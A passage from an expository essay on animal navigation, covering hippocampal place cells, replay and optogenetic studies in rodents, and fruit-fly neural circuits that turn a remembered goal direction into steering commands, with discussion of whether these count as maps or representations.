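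O'Keefe and Nadel tested the idea mainly against studies of animals with a damaged hippocampus. If a rat has learned to find food in the right arm of a T-maze, starting it from the opposite side shows whether it is going to a place or just turning right. They report that normal rats on open, raised mazes navigated by place at first and later switched to other strategies, while rats with hippocampal damage never navigated by place. O'Keefe adds that damaged animals cannot learn to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool, but have no trouble when they can see it.

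Their theory also predicts that damage should help when knowledge of places gets in the way. In one such task, a rat has to escape a shock by running into the compartment where it recently received one. Normal rats hesitate to go back there, and rats with hippocampal damage almost always learn the task faster. This is good evidence that the hippocampus is important for learning about places, because general damage to memory would be unlikely to speed up learning. It doesn't show how the hippocampus stores places, because an animal that remembered several places, each with a direction to take from it, might lose the same abilities.

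Place cells also respond to more than location. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2015) describes recordings in which the cells almost completely lost their preference for particular places when experimenters restrained the rat.

### Activity ahead of the animal and during rest

In 1994 O'Keefe conceded that a rat's map was tied to the rat's present location, but he speculated that more cognitively developed animals might shift their viewpoint in imagination without moving. Recordings of place cells firing in sequence suggest that even a rat's map is less tied to where the rat is. While a rat runs, its place cells also fire in rapid sequences that extend to places ahead of it. When it rests or sleeps after running along a track, they can fire again in the order of the places it passed, but much faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

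Recordings of replay show activity associated with places where the rat is not. This resembles decoupling, but a decoupled state must also be used for something while its object is absent, and recordings alone don't show whether replay is.

The best-known evidence that replay helps with planning comes from a task that Pfeiffer and Foster designed. Rats in a large arena alternated between a "Home" location, which changed only from one day to the next, and other locations that they had to search for. Before a rat set off for Home, some replay sequences matched the path it was about to take, even if it had never taken that path. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues repeated the task after injecting much of the hippocampus with a drug that silences cells. The drug barely affected the rats' performance.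 The same dose severely impaired their memory for a hidden platform whose position in a pool changed each day, so it was strong enough to stop the hippocampus from working normally.

The rats therefore didn't need replay of the path to run to Home. They may have used path integration instead, or another part of the brain may have worked out the route and passed it to the hippocampus. Replay could still help rats plan in other tasks or keep memories.

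Place cells also carry information about the goal, which a planned route needs. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded from rats in a maze where each choice point offered several directions. Place cells fired more when the rat moved in some directions than in others, and each cell's preferred directions converged on one point. These points were centred near the goal, and when the goal changed, they moved toward the new one. This pattern could guide a rat from anywhere in the maze, but the recordings don't show that rats use it that way.

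### Switching place cells on

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested whether place cells affect what an animal does. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and had to stop and lick in an unmarked reward zone to get sugar water. The researchers recorded about 600 cells per session, found those that fired in a particular part of the track, and used light to activate a chosen group as the mouse passed the middle.

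When researchers activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, the mice began to lick early, as if they had already reached it. On average, only about 14 of the targeted cells responded. Activating a larger number of cells that were not place cells didn't cause early licking, so general excitement of the hippocampus doesn't explain the result.

The reward-zone cells might have signalled that sugar was coming rather than where the mouse was. A second manipulation makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the researchers activated cells that normally fired near the start, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when they activated reward-zone cells, as one would expect if the mice thought they were further back than they were. The experiment is good evidence that mice use place cells to judge their position. But a mouse can stop at the right point on a straight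 track without knowing how several places lie relative to one another.

### Images instead of coordinates

Glennerster doubts that animals use place and grid cells as a coordinate map. He proposes that they move to change the image they see now into the one they would see at their goal. Most animals keep their gaze on one object as they move, then switch to another. As a person walks toward a door, for example, the door's image grows, and some neurons in the visual cortex respond to that kind of change whatever the object is. Such signals could guide each stage of a journey, and a stored network of images and the actions that link them could replace a map.

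Grid cells seem to be a problem for this proposal, because people often compare them to lines of longitude and latitude. Glennerster replies that a grid cell has no unique label, as a line of longitude does, because it fires in many places. On a straight path, a cell that fires every 30 centimetres fires at the tenth of these places just as it does at the first. Adding a cell that fires every 40 centimetres helps, because the two fire together only every 120 centimetres. With a third that fires every 50 centimetres, all three fire together only every six metres. A combination of cells can therefore specify a position, but only if something in the brain reads the combination in this way.

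A brain may not need to compute its coordinates to find the direction of a target. Glennerster discusses a model by Banino and colleagues that uses 512 units, some with grid-like responses, to learn directly which way a target lies. The model never computes a longitude or latitude, and the grid-like units have no special status.

Place cells in rats that went blind early in life closely resemble those of sighted rats, so stored images can't be the whole basis of the hippocampal signal. Glennerster allows for sensory states other than images. But if the links between those states also recorded distances and directions, the network would be the kind of graph that O'Keefe counts as a map.

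He also objects that nobody has explained in detail how neurons could convert everything a moving animal sees into positions in the world. Converting a single direction is much simpler, and researchers have found neurons in the fruit fly brain that do it.

### The fly's heading and goal

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how a fly converts a goal direction in the world ("allocentric") into a command to turn left or right ("egocentric"). They held each fly in place on a ball floating on air, with a screen around it showing one bright bar. The bar moved as the fly turned the ball, so it served as a distant landmark, like the sun. Flies here often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a steady but seemingly arbitrary angle to the bar.

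EPG cells, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain, track the fly's heading. At any moment one part of the ring is most active, and this peak of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The FC2 cells form a row and have their own peak. When the fly is walking steadily toward its goal, its heading and goal direction are the same, so recordings from that period can't show which one a peak follows.

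To separate the two, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90° and held it there for two seconds. The EPG peak moved by about 90°, as if the fly had turned, while the FC2 peak on average stayed where it was. The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly then turned back to its old heading, on the reasonable assumption that its goal had not changed.

They then set the goal themselves by using a laser to activate FC2 cells at two spots about half the row apart, which should correspond to nearly opposite directions. The flies switched between headings that differed by 166° on average. Flies whose FC2 cells didn't respond to the laser didn't switch this way. Activating one spot also reduced activity in the rest of the row, which may keep a fly to one goal at a time. The cross-wired vehicle has no such mechanism, so it heads for the gap between two equally bright lamps.

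### From a difference to a turn

A third set of neurons, the PFL3 cells, compares the heading with the goal. Half promote left turns and half promote right turns. Each half receives a copy of the heading that the wiring has rotated to one side, and is most active when this copy points toward the goal. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) models this rotation as 67.5°.

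The cosine of the angle between a rotated copy and the goal is a simple measure of how well they match. If the goal is 40° to the fly's right, the copy rotated to the right is 27.5° from it and the copy rotated to the left is 107.5° from it. The cosines are 0.89 and −0.30, so the right-turning cells win by 1.19. When the fly faces its goal, both copies are 67.5° away and there is no difference to make it turn. If e is the angle from the heading to the goal, the turning signal is

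cos(e − 67.5°) − cos(e + 67.5°) = 2 sin 67.5° sin e ≈ 1.85 sin e

The real cells respond less neatly, but in both studies the measured difference between the two sides roughly followed this curve. Mussells Pires and colleagues also activated PFL3 cells on one side of the brain, and the flies turned to that side. Activating similar neurons with different connections did not make the flies turn.

The formula gives a signal of zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, and the signal at 170° is no stronger than at 10°. Yet Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turned quickly when they faced the wrong way. They traced this to another set of neurons, the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers activated these cells with a chemical, the flies stopped walking forward and turned, often in an unpredictable direction. PFL2 cells seem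 to strengthen the turn when the error is large. They are quiet near the goal, which reduces the risk of overshooting, a problem in the light-chasing machine of 1943.

### Steering by a remembered direction

The fly may not need these internal representations to approach something it can see. *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates* (2025) notes that flies with a disrupted heading system can still steer toward a bright stripe, but can't hold an arbitrary angle to it. Both kinds of steering involve the same output neuron. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), this neuron receives signals from the goal circuit and more direct signals about smells and temperature.

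To test memory, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at a fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into the wind. They then stopped the air and moved the bar halfway round the fly. Normal flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG cells could face the wind while it blew but couldn't find its direction afterwards. Silencing about 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. These flies held about one fewer of six wind directions than normal flies did, as the researchers' model predicted.

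*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar memory in flies following a smell. The flies walked in darkness through a virtual corridor of cider-vinegar odour, with a steady wind to show direction. They repeatedly left the corridor, wandered in clean air and came back to its edge. While a fly was outside, its FC2 peak began to point toward the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing either the EPG or the FC2 cells made the flies worse at returning.

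When the researchers removed a slanting corridor while the fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction that had previously brought it back, even when this took it hundreds of millimetres from where it had last met the odour. A fly that had stored the edge's position would have been expected to stop and search there, so these flies had stored only the edge's direction.

### Whether the fly's goal signal is a map

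The FC2 signal is more like the helmsman's ordered heading than a chart. It doesn't include a distance, which an ant's home vector would need, or relate several places to one another, as a map would. Two flies a metre apart could therefore have the same FC2 activity and walk along parallel lines. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested only direction, though they suspect that the same circuit also steers insects toward particular locations.

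Moving the FC2 peak redirects the fly, but whether the peak represents the goal depends on the definition of representation. The peak passes several of the tests more clearly than a thermostat's dial does. It carries information about a direction, the fly uses that information, and the peak was wrong once the odour corridor had gone. It also passes Ward's test for states that direct action, since the same peak produces a left or right turn depending on the fly's heading. Unlike Watt's governor, the circuit has separate parts for the current value and the desired one.

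The signal may even meet Lee and Calder's conditions for a structural representation without being a map of places. Neighbouring parts of the row correspond to neighbouring directions, this order guides the turn, and the fly uses the signal when it can't sense the edge. It is less clear whether the signal meets their fourth condition, detecting a mismatch. When a corridor changed direction halfway along, most flies kept to the old direction and rarely found the new section. They did better after training in which they met the odour while walking in the direction the new section required. So the flies could correct the memory after new encounters with the odour, but they usually didn't correct it just because they failed to find the odour.

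William Ramsey could still call the FC2 cells relays. Mussells Pires and colleagues point out that the cells may only pass on a goal that the fly stores elsewhere, perhaps in the strengths of connections between neurons. In some of their recordings, the peak drifted although the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. If the cells are relays, though, the stored goal would itself be a candidate for a representation.

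The main uncertainty about place cells is how animals use them. A direct test of whether a rat steers by a map would alter the stored position of one place relative to the others, then start the rat from several points it had never used to reach that place. If the rat steers by a map, it should head for the altered position from every starting point.
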